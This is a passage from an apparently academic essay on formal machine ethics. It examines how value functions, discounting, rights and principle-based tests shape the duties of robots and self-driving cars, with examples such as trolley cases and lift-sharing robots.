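A shared scale causes more serious problems when it has to yield the duties of several agents. In the shoes game, each player ought to keep both shoes, although both would do better if each gave one. A shared value can reproduce these two duties by assigning 1 to the outcome in which both keep everything and 0 to all the others. But then the players as a group also ought to keep everything, even though both would prefer the outcome in which each gives one shoe, which has value 0. Two companies' robots with such a score would hog a shared lift and still pass every test of their individual and joint duties. Bartha's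 proposal to let values vary from agent to agent avoids this problem but requires a separate decision about what is good for the group.

### Histories without an end

A robot that earns one point a day forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns two, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Engineers usually avoid this problem by discounting later rewards. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's account of EAU, the discount factor is there for a mathematical rather than a moral reason, which is to ensure that the calculation converges.

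Suppose a robot makes one decision per second and has a discount factor of 0.99. A point ten minutes from now is worth 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, points today, so a harm of 1,000 points at that time counts as a loss of only 2.4 points now. If the robot can gain 3 points now by leaving a trolley in front of a fire exit, and a fire ten minutes later leads to that harm, the robot ought to leave the trolley there.

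Discounting also affects how the robot handles risk. Suppose it can reach a patient in one step with a 90% chance of success, or in twelve steps with certainty. If arriving is worth 1, the gamble has a discounted value of 0.891 and the safe route 0.886, so the robot chooses the gamble. A higher discount factor would correct this, but the same error would occur on a map with a long enough safe route.

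The best defence of discounting is that it accounts for the chance that the process stops. If a robot has a 1% chance of shutting down after each step, its expected total reward equals the sum of its rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. That may be a fair way to treat the rewards for its mission. But the people it injures stay injured after it shuts down, so their injuries need a much weaker discount or none.

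Long-run averages have the opposite fault, because a single crash that loses the robot 1,000 points makes no difference to an average over an endless future. If the robot works equally well afterwards, it has no duty to avoid the crash. A designer can fix this by comparing running totals and ranking one history above another if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A robot that avoids the crash then stays 1,000 points ahead. Some pairs of histories keep overtaking each other and can't be ranked this way, but a partial ordering can accommodate them.

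### Effects nobody can foresee

The value of a complete history covers all the consequences of an act, however distant. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have hardly any idea what those consequences are. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Everyday acts can have such effects too. A car that brakes delays the drivers behind it by a few seconds, which may change who meets whom and which children are born.

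Suppose that over the next minute yielding is worth 7 and merging hard is worth 3, and that either could have later effects worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. In DAU, these possible later effects remove the duty to yield, just as a possible tyre burst did.

EAU does better if the distant effects are as likely to be good as bad whichever action the car takes, because they then cancel out and yielding keeps its 4-point advantage. Hilary Greaves defended this kind of reply in 2016 for cases where we have no reason to expect the distant effects to favour one act over another. She argued that it fails where we have serious reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. A decision to make self-driving taxis very cheap is probably like that, since it could prevent crashes, fill the roads and change where people live. Slightly uneven odds can also undo the cancellation. If the distant effects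 of yielding are worth either 1,000 or −1,000, and the chance of the good one is 49.8% instead of 50%, yielding loses its entire advantage.

In practice, designers cut the tree off after a short time. This is sensible for braking and merging, and safer than letting a car act on guesses about the distant future. But the machine will miss slow harms that people could have predicted, such as the traffic when a fleet's cars all save a minute by driving through the same village, so someone has to check for these separately. Van Berkel and Lyon mention agents' limited foresight about later values as a topic for future work.

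### Rights and special duties

In two well-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, its driver can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, a bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2022) reports that about 90% of people would turn the trolley and about 90% would refuse to push the man. If a designer scores histories by deaths alone, both cases have the same values, −1 for acting and −5 for not acting, so DAU requires the push. A self-driving car with these values would ram an occupied car into the path of a runaway lorry to save five pedestrians.

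Histories contain acts as well as deaths, so the designer can add a penalty for using someone in this way, but any finite penalty can be outweighed if enough is at stake. Suppose each death lowers a history's value by 10 points and the ramming itself lowers it by 100. The car will then refuse to ram anyone to save up to ten people, but it will have a duty to do so if twelve people are in the lorry's path.

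DAU can make the right absolute without infinite numbers, because it uses only the order of the outcomes. The designer ranks every history in which the car violates the right below every history in which it doesn't. This works when the results are certain. But if each of the car's actions could lead to a violation, however improbable, the actions' ranges of outcomes overlap and the duty disappears. In EAU, an absolute priority lets a slight difference in the risk of a violation override everything else, the same fault that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler found in strictly ranked norms.

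Another problem is that if the values count rights violations by anyone, the car ought to ram one innocent driver to prevent two other cars from each ramming one. Most defenders of rights would reject that conclusion. Counting only the car's own violations avoids it, but then each car needs its own value function. The car would also still violate one right today to avoid violating two next week, like the murderer who kills one person today instead of ten tomorrow.

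Special duties raise the same difficulty. Suppose a nurse robot owes more to its own patient than to others. If the designer gives that patient extra weight on a shared scale, every robot on the ward has to favour that patient. If the designer instead rewards any robot for attending to its own patient, a robot ought to abandon its patient whenever doing so lets two other robots stay with theirs.

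Wright follows Kant in distinguishing *duties of right*, which others may rightfully enforce, from ethical duties, whose application people can reasonably dispute, and doesn't assign rights numerical values. On this view, public law has already settled that the man on the footbridge has a right not to be killed to save others, and this right takes priority over the ethical duty to help the five people on the track. The trolley driver has conflicting legal duties not to kill, so giving law priority doesn't settle what the driver should do. Wright accepts saving the greater number as a fallback, but holds that legislators or courts ultimately have to decide, and may decide differently in different places.

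### Doing more than duty requires

Suppose that on every round a delivery robot passes two people who need help with a heavy door. Its owner thinks it ought to help at least one of them and that helping both would be generous. No reward of the kind discussed above can express this if only optimal policies are acceptable. The equation for the fire doors applies here too. If helping both, helping only the first and helping only the second are all optimal, then so is helping neither. A reward of one point per person helped makes helping both a duty.

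Abel and colleagues also consider a looser criterion, which fits this case. Acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one. If each person helped earns one point and discounting is ignored, the four policies score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 1 separates the acceptable ones from the last. If the robot's duty is to do what every policy that meets the threshold guarantees, it ought to help at least one person, and helping both is better but not obligatory. The designer has to justify the threshold, and a fixed one lets the robot ignore the second person even when it has nothing else to do.

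Although a machine has no life of its own to give up, it still needs the category of acts that are good but not required, because its decisions can sacrifice its passengers. Suppose a car can save two pedestrians only by driving into a wall and killing the person inside. A value function that counts deaths obliges it to do so. A driver alone in the car who chose this would be a hero, but an autonomous car would be imposing the sacrifice on its passenger.

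### Principles instead of values

Surveys could be an independent source of values. In the Moral Machine Experiment, millions of people said online what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Most preferred to save more lives, but they also generally preferred to save the young over the old, the fit over the overweight, and people of high status over people of low status. Wright thinks a car that acted on these preferences would be immoral because it would fail to respect people as equals.

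Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to learning a machine's values from data at all, because how people behave doesn't imply how a machine ought to behave. Removing the biased data doesn't solve this, because we need principles to decide which data are biased, and learning those principles from data would be circular. Professional ethicists' judgements are no safer, since studies have found that they are biased too.

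Their alternative is to write a machine's decisions as rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and to put each rule through three tests:

- *Generalisation*: the reasons would still hold if everyone to whom they apply acted on them.
- *Autonomy*: the rule doesn't interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent.
- *Utility*: no alternative that passes the other tests does more good.

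For example, an ambulance might use its siren whenever this gets it to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did so on every trip, drivers might stop making way and the siren would no longer save time, so the rule would fail the generalisation test. The principle sets the conditions a rule must meet to be ethical, and observation is needed to check whether they hold. Popular opinion still matters as one of the facts to observe. Pulling out without waiting for a gap causes accidents and fails the utility test where drivers don't expect it, but in other places drivers expect it and make allowances.

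This explains where values come from more clearly than DAU or EAU does, but the tests have their own problems. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking passes the autonomy test because it's *possible*, even if improbable, that the other car won't crash. Driving on fails because the pedestrian cannot survive it. If the pedestrian had a 1% chance of leaping clear, driving on would apparently pass too, so a rare good outcome can excuse an act. DAU has a related problem, because a rare bad outcome can cancel a duty. The test's result also depends heavily on how the designer words the reasons. Kim and colleagues ask for the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, but a machine has only the reasons that its designer wrote down.

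A designer can combine the tests with DAU by deleting the actions that fail and ranking the rest by value. The man on the footbridge is then safe however many people are on the track. But if every available action fails a test, none are left to rank. To find the least bad action, the designer has to restore the deleted actions and specify how bad each violation is.

Wright's public law can also produce such conflicts. A city might require drivers to stop at stop signs, forbid them to stop outside military bases, and then put up a stop sign outside a base. Wright wants a logic that can express both this conflict and the requirement that somebody resolve it. Standard deontic logic, DAU and EAU cannot describe the conflict. Rules with exceptions would work, but Wright leans towards belief revision, a formal theory of how to change a set of statements while keeping it consistent, because it makes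 every change to the law explicit.

Law has advantages over a designer's intuitions because it is public and courts settle disputes about it. Wright also argues that legal duties are more precise than ethical ones and so easier to build into a machine. But traffic law often relies on phrases such as "reasonable care", and before a car can apply such a phrase, somebody has to decide how to weigh delay against risk.
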